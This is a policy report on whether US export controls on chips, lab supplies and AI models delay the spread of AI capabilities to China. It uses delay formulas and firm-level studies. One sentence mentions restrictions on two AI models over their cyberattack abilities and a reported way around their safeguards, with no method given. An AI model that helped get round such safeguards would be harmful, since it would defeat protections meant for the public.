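# Do export controls slow the spread of AI capabilities, including those used in biological research?

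## What export controls cover and how AI capabilities spread

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries, users or uses. Most export controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses, such as lasers, toxins, machine tools and computer chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the dual-use rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. Since 2022, BIS has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Beyond Chips*, a paper from the think tank American Action Forum, traces how the restrictions then widened to cover chipmaking machines (with Dutch and Japanese cooperation), rented computing power and, in 2026, some AI models.

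Governments hope export controls will delay diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others who can use it. A control can do this only if it restricts something the recipient needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, so its exact legal scope matters.

### How a licence requirement works

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists questions for exporters to answer, including what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

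The first two lead to a list and a chart. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains, the list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and every entry has a short code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. An entry also names its reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation. Each reason corresponds to a column in the chart and each country to a row. An X where the two meet means that the exporter needs a licence, unless an exception applies. (Some entries skip the chart and state their own requirements.)

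BIS illustrates the procedure with a made-up item worth $10,000 on its way to Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and Chad has an X in the national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a licence. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because the item's entry caps it at $5,000, so the exporter must check whether another exception does.

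An export may need a licence because of its recipient or use, even where the chart shows no X. Exports of specified items to foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. In May 2025, BIS warned that a supplier could also break the rules by sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the warning applies if the supplier knows that the chips will train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

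When an export requires a licence, officials can approve or refuse it under a stated review policy. They can change that policy without changing the list of controlled items, so the list alone does not show every change in a control. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, which made refusal the default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. Under the conditions in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the sale must not reduce the supply available to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the product.

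### Why the rules reach goods made abroad

American export rules also apply to many products that no American company makes. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over foreign goods that derive from American technology. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a product that contains no American parts and never passes through the United States can still fall under the rules if its maker used American design software or American-designed equipment. In December 2024, the rules were extended to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American-origin chip, when the buyer is in China or is one of certain listed factories. BIS presumes that all such machines contain one.

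BIS applies this reasoning even to chips from China. According to Mondaq's summary of its May 2025 guidance, BIS considers it likely that Huawei's Ascend processors were made with American software or equipment and without the necessary licences, so anyone who uses them "risks violating" US rules. It is unclear how much the guidance matters inside China, where BIS has few means of enforcing it.

Elsewhere the claim is persuasive because few companies make the key products. According to figures cited by the American Action Forum, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. AI development also needs data and skilled people, which are much harder to control at the source.

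### Chips, laboratory supplies and models

The most elaborate export controls apply to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The October 2022 rule therefore covered chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

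Such a rule needs a test of which chips count as advanced. The 2022 test relied partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS replaced this measure a year later with performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. TPP is the chip's operations per second weighted by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The change brought some less capable chips under the export controls.

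Controls on biological items have a different purpose, and the formal reasons for them include preventing the spread of chemical and biological weapons. One category of the control list covers chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and in January 2025 BIS extended its controls to some laboratory instruments. Reagents, the substances used in laboratory experiments, need a licence if the list covers them or if the recipient or use is restricted. Regulators ask about the user as well as the item because much of this equipment is useful for both medicine and weapons work.

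Export controls covered AI models last, when the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, of January 2025 created an entry for model weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. The entry applied to certain advanced models with closed (unpublished) weights, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) notes. The rule's stated aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. BIS never enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the agency deleted the entry in November 2026. Separately, in June 2026, the government restricted foreign access to two models from the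 American developer Anthropic, citing their cyberattack abilities and a reported way around their safeguards.

### US chip controls since October 2022

| Date | Step | Main change | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad chip rule | Licences for certain advanced chips, supercomputer uses and chipmaking equipment, aimed at China | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| October 2023 | Tightening | Performance-density test; licence requirements extend to 43 countries | Mondaq |
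| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips; in May 2025 BIS announces that it will not enforce it | Mondaq |
| December 2025 | Opening to H200 sales | President Trump allows sales to approved Chinese customers; case-by-case review follows in January 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Holland & Knight |

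The AI Diffusion Rule would mainly have affected countries other than China and Russia. Eighteen close partners could have received chips under an exception, and most other countries would have needed a licence, an approved status or some other exception. China and Russia would have remained almost entirely shut out. The older controls on China did not depend on the rule, and Mondaq notes that they remained in force when BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

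The H200 decision was the one that actually loosened controls on China, though only partly. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that 25 percent of the proceeds were to go to the US government. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in November 2026 it was no longer shipping these chips to China. Approved sales therefore have to be counted separately from actual shipments.

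The interim remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026) and could still revise the rule's terms.

Congress may soon add more export controls. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had yet to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, though the version that Lau and colleagues described two days earlier contained a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips abroad, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment.

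The Commerce Department can now tighten or loosen controls on chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. One of these bills, the Overwatch Act, would also give legislators a larger role in reviewing such changes.

### How a capability reaches others

The most demanding way to acquire AI capabilities is to train one's own model. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips, data, and people who know how to use both. Chip controls affect this route directly. Controls on chipmaking equipment affect it later, by hindering domestic substitution, the replacement of restricted imports with domestic products.

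A developer can also train on chips it never imports by renting time on them in another party's data centre. The legal status of this remote access was unclear for years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity lay outside the regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it believed it needed one. BIS claimed that authority in its November 2026 rule without the bill, which may give the rule's opponents an argument in court.

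A customer who pays for access to a finished model sends questions to the developer's servers and receives answers, without needing the model's weights or any advanced chips. Restrictions on chip exports therefore don't affect this customer, but a limit on who may use the model, such as the one on Anthropic's model, can end that access immediately.

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The AI Diffusion Rule did not cover these weights. Chip limits still have some effect, since models need chips to run as well as to train, but they constrain a company that serves millions of users far more than a laboratory that makes a few queries a day.

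AI capabilities can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities. The developer first needs answers from the stronger model, through a paid account or a downloaded copy, and then needs chips for the training. Limits on access can obstruct the first step, and chip controls can obstruct the second. Neither measure alone prevents distillation, because the new model can be much smaller than the original.

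Knowledge also spreads through people and publications. US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* calls a "deemed export." The chip rules also restrict some work by Americans for foreign chipmakers. But licensing rules are harder to apply to an engineer's general experience, and a method in a published paper is available to readers everywhere.

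Biological AI models, which learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences to predict or design biological molecules, spread by the same routes. Using them in research usually also requires making and testing the molecules, and controls on laboratory equipment and reagents apply at that stage. These controls can also affect the training of new models, since laboratory measurements supply much of the data, but they do not prevent anyone from downloading an existing model.

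### Stopping, slowing and keeping a lead

In public debate, people often conflate three aims of export controls. The first is to stop diffusion, which means preventing a rival from gaining a capability at all, or at least for as long as it matters. The second is to slow diffusion, so that the rival gains the capability later than it otherwise would have. The third is to keep a lead over the rival, and the size of that lead depends on how fast both sides advance.

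Export controls can slow Chinese developers without lengthening the American lead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that American developers will reach a certain capability in January 2028 and Chinese developers, without controls, in January 2029. If controls move the Chinese date to July 2029, they delay Chinese developers by six months and lengthen the lead from twelve months to eighteen. Now suppose that lost sales also leave American firms with less money for research, and their own date slips to July 2028. The Chinese delay is still six months, but the lead is back to twelve months. The lead could also grow without any delay to Chinese developers if American developers worked faster.

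Two of these aims appeared at the Senate hearing of 3 December 2026. Senator Scott wanted to stop advanced chips from going to China, saying "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The hearing's title, "Protecting America's AI Advantage", referred to keeping a lead (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In January, Jeffrey Kessler, the BIS official in charge, had defended H200 sales on the ground that they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". This is also an argument about leadership, but it concerns the market position of American suppliers, and sales that improve that position may also speed up Chinese research.

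The sensible aim depends on the capability. A one-year lead may matter a good deal in a military or commercial contest. It matters much less with biological weapons, because a group able to cause an epidemic is just as dangerous if it gets the technology later than others. To be justified there, controls must either stop particular actors from getting the technology or delay its spread long enough for others to prepare defences.

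The American Action Forum concludes that policymakers should expect export controls to slow China but not to stop it. It cites the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports. It says those restrictions delayed rivals without preventing them from acquiring the technology, but it does not measure the delay. It also cites the capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that developers can adapt to a shortage of computing power. These models are good evidence that the controls have not stopped Chinese AI, but they do not show whether DeepSeek would have built the same models sooner, or better ones, with all the chips it wanted.

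## What a delay would look like and how it could be measured

The counterfactual delay is the time between the date an actor gains a capability under export controls and the date it would have gained it without them. Nobody can observe the second date, so researchers have to estimate it, either with a model or by comparing the actor with a similar one that the controls did not affect.

The capability lag is easier to measure than the delay caused by controls, since it is the time by which one group's best models trail another's, whatever the cause. But suppose that Chinese models trail American ones by eight months. The controls caused all eight months if Chinese developers would otherwise have drawn level, and none if they would have been eight months behind anyway. Chinese developers might even have been further behind without controls, if the shortage of chips pushed them towards better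 methods. Changes in the lag are just as ambiguous, because the lag also shrinks when American developers slow down.

A rival developer's success or failure doesn't settle whether export controls delayed it. DeepSeek's success left the question open, and a developer that fails may have lacked money, data or skilled staff as well as chips.

### The simplest model

A rough estimate of the delay assumes that a capability requires a fixed amount of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient, one chip can do the work of three. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of h, effective compute grows by a factor of g × h each year.

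Now let controls divide the developer's physical compute by k and leave both growth rates alone. Effective compute must grow by an extra factor of k before it reaches the required amount, which takes

delay in years = log k / log(g × h)

The delay does not depend on the size of the requirement, so every capability that was still out of reach when the controls began arrives late by the same amount.

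As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose k is 5, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and the delay is log 5 / log 15 years, or about 7 months. If diversion and remote access double the compute that the developer can use, k falls to 2.5 and the delay to about 4 months. The developer could also halve k legally by doubling the share of its chips used for training, which would leave fewer chips to serve its customers.

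Delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in compute, so even severe cuts produce modest delays. At these growth rates, a one-year delay would require a fifteenfold cut, and a two-year delay a 225-fold cut. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the delay further. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 3 to 60 times. At 60 times, the fivefold cut delays the developer by only a little over 3 months.

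Controls cause longer delays if they also slow the growth of compute, as limits on chipmaking equipment could. Suppose that growth falls from fivefold to threefold a year, on top of the initial fivefold cut in compute. A capability that was two years away required effective compute to grow 225-fold. The developer now starts with a fifth of the compute, so it needs 1,125-fold growth but gets only ninefold growth each year. That takes about 3.2 years, so the capability arrives about 14 months late. A capability four years away would arrive about 20 months late, because the shortfall widens every year.

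### When the delay is zero

The formula doesn't apply to capabilities that the reduced stock of chips can already support. In the example, a developer that keeps a fifth of its compute faces no delay in reaching any capability that needs a fifth or less of the original amount. A capability that needs half of the original amount arrives about 4 months late instead of 7.

The delay is also zero for anyone who can download the finished model and has the hardware to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that US chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. But if a chip shortage delays the publisher's next model, everyone waiting for those weights is delayed too.

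The hardware needed to run a published model varies widely. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. But the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for its open-weight Kimi K3. Most small laboratories have fewer than that, so they can't run the model on their own machines even though its weights are public.

### What formal models of diffusion add

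The argument behind the formula goes back to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which treats AI development as two conversions. Money buys compute at a rate set by hardware prices, and compute produces performance at a rate set by algorithms. Both rates improve over time, producing what the paper calls an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that any given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. In one of the paper's examples, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets better performance for the same money.

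Together, these effects mean that the biggest spender reaches a new capability first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually an individual. By then, the biggest spender has something better. An export control that makes compute scarcer or more expensive moves a developer back in this order but doesn't stop it from eventually reaching the capability.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that all developers have equal access to better algorithms, and that they use only models they train themselves. When they relax these assumptions, the gap between leaders and followers widens if leaders spend more or keep their algorithms secret, and narrows if anyone publishes model weights. The gap also closes if performance reaches a ceiling, since followers can still improve when the leader cannot. Pilz and colleagues also note that some specialised biological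 models may need little training compute, so they would be among the first models that almost everyone could develop.

A follower also learns from the leader, which the simple formula leaves out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower whose capability rises each month through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. The second part closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it is large when the gap is wide and fades as the follower approaches. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower draws level after

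catch-up time in months = ln(1 + u) / δ

δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from learning to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. Gan takes two values from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. For both values to hold, about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader.

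Gan then tries some stylised restrictions in a fuller version of the model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5, and halving the spread of knowledge from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. Restricting knowledge adds more delay than slowing research mostly because the cut is bigger, so the result is only weak support for guarding algorithms instead of chips. In the constant-speed version, a 10 percent cut in either research speed or knowledge spread adds about 0.6 months.

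These figures are based on judgments about a hypothetical pause, so they are not estimates of what chip controls have achieved. But they suggest that a follower who learns a lot from the leader can lose much of its own research capacity without falling far behind.

Commey's model is about withholding an AI system's weights, but its treatment of alternative routes applies to other restrictions too. In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, and its average wait in years is one divided by its yearly rate of success. A group may have several independent routes, such as training its own model, stealing weights, distillation or waiting for a foreign release, and their rates add up. Closing one of two equally fast routes therefore doubles the average wait, while closing one of ten lengthens it by 11 percent.

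Groups also find substitutes at different rates. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute after about 13 months on average and ordinary defenders after about 17, so withholding the model gives the adversaries a head start. The result reverses if defenders are much faster. With average waits of 8 months for defenders and five years for adversaries, publishing the model adds 3.7 times as much expected capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year. Casual attackers with no other route face the longest delay. No single number can therefore describe the delay from a restriction on models. Commey lists the quantities that nobody has yet measured, beginning with the time a sophisticated actor needs to find a substitute.

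### Does efficiency depend on compute?

The simple formula assumes that efficiency keeps growing at the same rate when chips are scarce. This is its most doubtful assumption, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use chips.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the opposite assumption in its extreme form, that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of capability. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. They apply the model to projections by the American developer OpenAI, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays systems that complete month-long tasks half the time from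 2029 to 2033, and systems that do so 80 percent of the time by about seven years.

In the worked example, a fivefold cut puts the developer's compute exactly one year behind its old path. If all its efficiency gains come from its own experiments, its algorithms eventually fall a year behind as well, and the delay rises from 7 months to 12. In the version where compute growth also drops to threefold, the same assumption would lower efficiency growth from threefold to about 2.1-fold, and the capability that was two years away would arrive about 22 months late instead of 14.

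Whitfill and colleagues' evidence supports the link in their model between compute and capability, but not the link between experiments and better algorithms, which is the one that matters here. They compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms, and found that time horizon rose with training compute in much the same way in both. Their main model also leaves out methods that a restricted developer can read about in a paper or learn from a new employee.

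In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some algorithms help large developers more than small ones, which is a different reason to doubt independence. Earlier work had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and retrained them, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for what they had not tested. Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one.

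If future improvements follow this pattern, a developer with fewer chips will benefit less from each one, even when it can read about them for free. It may also fail to notice them, because they look unimpressive in small tests. However, the evidence comes from very small models, and the estimates for commercial-scale training are a long extrapolation from them. The evidence also covers innovations only up to 2023, before the rise of models trained to reason at length.

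*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power used to develop each. About half could have been developed with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

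The estimates cover only the experiments in the original papers. They miss failed attempts, many of the later tests at larger scale, and whatever closed laboratories keep secret. The requirements are also rising. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and look for different kinds of improvement, so past usage may overstate what they really need. (The record of Chinese firms offers a more direct test of how scarcity affects innovation.)

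The Transformer shows how both findings can be true. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, according to Barnett's catalogue, but Gundlach and colleagues report that its benefits grow with scale. A shortage of compute may therefore limit discoveries less than it limits what developers gain from them. In the example of a fivefold cut, the delay is 7 months if algorithmic progress is fully independent of compute and 12 months if it is fully dependent. The actual delay is probably between the two.

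The other weak assumption is that k stays fixed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that a performance gap created by the controls is unlikely to last long, because Chinese chip and memory makers are improving and Chinese developers can use data centres abroad. If k falls back to one, later capabilities arrive on time, but those due while k was above one were still late. k can also rise, as in the example with slower growth, where it goes from 5 to almost 14 in two years.

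### How much a delay is worth

How much a seven-month delay matters depends on what happens in that time. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) centres its case on the question of how close superintelligence is, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. If it were close, and if only the best chips could produce it, even a short delay might let the United States get there first and gain a permanent advantage. If it were distant, the controls would mainly shut American suppliers out of a huge market and leave it to Chinese competitors. The commentary credits the question to Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman, who favour tighter controls if superintelligence is achievable.

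In February 2026, Brookings judged that AI progress had levelled off and that looser controls were therefore reasonable. That premise has not held up, as by August Barnett saw "no clear sign of slowing" in AI capabilities. The argument for tying controls to the pace of progress still holds, but it now supports tight controls more than loose ones.

Faster progress shortens the delay in months, as the formula shows, but the restricted developer still has only a fifth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. Three months of very fast progress may matter as much as a year of slow progress, so a delay in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the field is moving.

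The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group critical of the controls, observed in 2026 that the debate had moved from whether controls can contain China to "for how long". It doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a conflict, though this is more an assertion than a finding. It also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain power by using new technologies throughout their economies, not by inventing them first. If Ding is right, the date when China first gains a capability matters less than how widely its firms can afford to use it, and chip controls could still limit that use for years after the first Chinese model with that capability appears.

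The value of an extra month of delay may also depend on how long the lead already is. Gan treats a lead as time to respond. In an illustrative agreement between two rivals to pause AI development, each must be able to detect cheating in time to react, and monitoring costs money. The agreement works only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. An extra month that lifts the lead above such a threshold is worth far more than an extra month elsewhere. If a delay is meant to give people time to prepare defences, its value also depends on how they use that time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require the biggest developers to assess the risks of a dangerous capability and share information before the capability spreads.

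### Outcomes that would reveal an effect

Researchers cannot observe a delay directly, so they have to infer it from its effects. One common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar unaffected group. This can work for ordinary companies, of which there are thousands, but it works poorly for leading AI developers because there are few of them and the controls also affect the American ones through lost sales and changed prices.

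The choice of dates can also create or hide an effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI competition, includes a period in which a firm has a capability that outsiders cannot see. The time between announcement and release also varies. Commey records that OpenAI released the largest version of its GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after eleven days. Comparing announcement dates can therefore give a very different lag from comparing the dates when models became available to download.

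The most useful safeguard is to decide in advance what the data would look like if the controls had no effect. The table describes this for six outcomes, from chip supply to laboratory work. Laboratory turnaround is the time from planning an experiment to having its result.

| Outcome | Main confounder | What it would show if controls had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | China's own limits on chip imports | Chinese developers' usable compute, including rented chips, grows as fast as their budgets and electricity supply allow |
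| Training scale | Developers may choose smaller runs because better algorithms make them sufficient | The largest Chinese training runs keep their earlier size relative to American ones, after allowing for spending |
| Release lag | Developers hold finished models back for different lengths of time | The lag follows its earlier trend, after allowing for changes in the speed of American developers |
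| Number of capable actors | Published weights give people capabilities without any training | The number of developers able to train a model of a given standard grows equally fast in restricted and comparable unrestricted countries |
| Volume of use | Demand differs between countries | Chinese providers meet demand without unusual prices, queues or usage limits |
| Laboratory turnaround | Funding, staffing and ordinary supply problems | Experiments that need controlled supplies slow down no more than similar experiments that don't |

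## Studies of Chinese firms under export controls

Economists have used difference-in-differences to study ordinary Chinese companies, many of which have lost access to American goods since 2007. Their findings conflict on whether the affected firms then did more research or less. The studies measure money and patents, so they are better evidence of how firms respond to a shortage than of how long it delays them.

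### The 2007 China Rule

In June 2007, BIS began requiring licences for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they would serve a military purpose in China. The draft of this "China Rule" from a year earlier covered 77 product codes from the international customs classification. After public comments, BIS reviewed how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. It then dropped 18 codes and kept 59.

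*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares treated firms, which had imported at least one of the 59 restricted products before 2007, with control firms, which had imported at least one product under the 18 dropped codes and none of the restricted products.

If the share of firms filing a patent rises from 10 to 17 percent in the treated group and from 10 to 14 percent in the control group, the estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two rises, or 3 percentage points. The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as the general boom in Chinese patenting.

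The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can test this directly, but Liu and colleagues found no divergence between the groups in patenting or in research and development (R&D) spending before the rule. They also compared firms in the same county and year, and allowed for differences in earlier growth and research. The groups still differ because BIS chose which products to drop based partly on whether China could get them elsewhere.

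The rule led treated firms to cut the value of their restricted imports from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the control group. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fully replace the lost US imports.

Firms exposed to the export controls raised their R&D spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patents related to the restricted products rose by 65.1 percent and other patents by 41.6 percent, which suggests that the firms did more than copy what they could no longer buy. Privately owned firms accounted for most of the response. However, these increases were from low levels. The share of firms reporting any R&D rose by only 3.6 percentage points, and the share filing any patent rose by 2.8 percentage points.

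The rise in R&D is also less certain than it looks. When Liu and colleagues paired each treated firm with a control firm of similar size, productivity and research history, the effect on R&D was no longer statistically significant, although the effects on patents were. Under a third method, which needs complete records for every firm and so uses a much smaller sample, R&D and related patents rose significantly, but total patents did not. The increase in related patents is the most consistent finding.

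Copying of foreign technology is unlikely to explain the rise in patenting. Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, and Chinese law has required inventions to be new by world standards since 2008. However, a patented invention can be new and still have little value.

Chinese companies that sold the restricted kinds of product to treated firms increased their related patents by 361 percent. That is 0.07 extra patents per supplier each year, or one for every 14 suppliers, from a starting level of about 0.02. The records of who supplied whom begin only in 2014, and the study applies them to earlier years. A company that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would therefore count as a supplier from the start, which could exaggerate the effect.

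The treated firms' additional research did not lead to faster growth. By 2013, when the data end, their sales were on average 3.4 percent lower than expected based on the control group, and their capital was 5.7 percent lower.

### Firms on the Entity List

The China Rule restricted sales of certain products to any buyer in China who wanted them for military use. The Entity List restricts specific organisations' access to nearly everything covered by US export rules, and BIS usually reviews applications to supply them under a presumption of denial.

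Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 listed Chinese firms in a global patent database for their World Bank study, *Technological Decoupling?*. Before 2018 these firms filed an average of 81 patents a year, compared with 14 for other Chinese firms in the data, so Cao and colleagues matched each one with an unlisted firm in the same sector that had a similar patent history. Their main comparison covers firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019.

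After listing, these firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than their matches. The drop was 14.0 percent when patents were weighted by how often other inventors cited them, so quality fell as well as quantity. The estimated drop in the unweighted count was about 24 percent under a method designed for policies that affect firms in different years. Applications to American, European and international patent offices also fell, but a firm that expects to lose its foreign customers has less reason to seek patents abroad, even if it is inventing as much as before.

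Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline in patenting, filing roughly 19 percent fewer patents after they were listed. Listed firms without such collaborators filed more, mainly because they applied for patents in years when they would otherwise have filed none. Between 2002 and 2012, American inventors contributed to about a third of the Chinese patents granted through the American, European and international systems. The number of American inventors per patent fell after firms were listed, and inventors from Japan, South Korea and other rich Asian economies did not clearly replace them.

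This is good evidence that a listing can do damage by cutting off contact between people as well as the supply of goods. But some of the damage may have come from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that made scientific contacts riskier around the same time. Cao and colleagues account for events that affected a whole sector in a given year, though they do not separately estimate what happened to unlisted firms with American collaborators, which the wider tensions may also have hurt.

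Total patenting hardly fell among the strongest firms, those in the top tenth of patent holders in their industry. Firms in sectors close to the technological frontier also did better than the rest. A leading AI developer might be as resilient if it mainly needed knowledge, but its need for chips makes the comparison uncertain.

The financial damage was much greater than the loss of patents. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from the American research organisation MITRE, covers the 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list that had enough financial data. In the five years after listing, their revenue was 58 percent lower than predicted from comparison firms, their employment 33 percent lower and their total assets 36 percent lower. The revenue gap was 35 percent after one year and 82 percent after five, although the five-year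 figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020.

Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency and concluded that listings shrink firms but do not, on average, put them out of business. The sample partly guarantees this result, because it includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing. It therefore leaves out any that collapsed quickly, and some of the worst losses with them. The data can also overstate the harm, because a listed company can move business to a new affiliate that is not on the list, and the study could not observe such moves. The listed company's accounts would then show a collapse in revenue even though the wider group had kept its engineers and technology.

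The large drop in revenue is also odd, since a listing restricts what a firm can buy and not what it can sell. The firm's products may have become worse, or it may have been unable to make enough of them. But customers may also have left because they saw a listed supplier as a risk, in which case the drop would be weak evidence of lost technology. The study cannot separate these explanations.

### Did listed firms spend more on research?

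Several studies report that Chinese firms increased R&D after being placed on the U.S. Entity List. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that R&D intensity among publicly traded manufacturers rose by 16.58 percent in the year after they were placed on the list. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which uses data on publicly traded companies from 2017 to 2022, reports increases in R&D and patent applications, mostly among firms in highly competitive markets.

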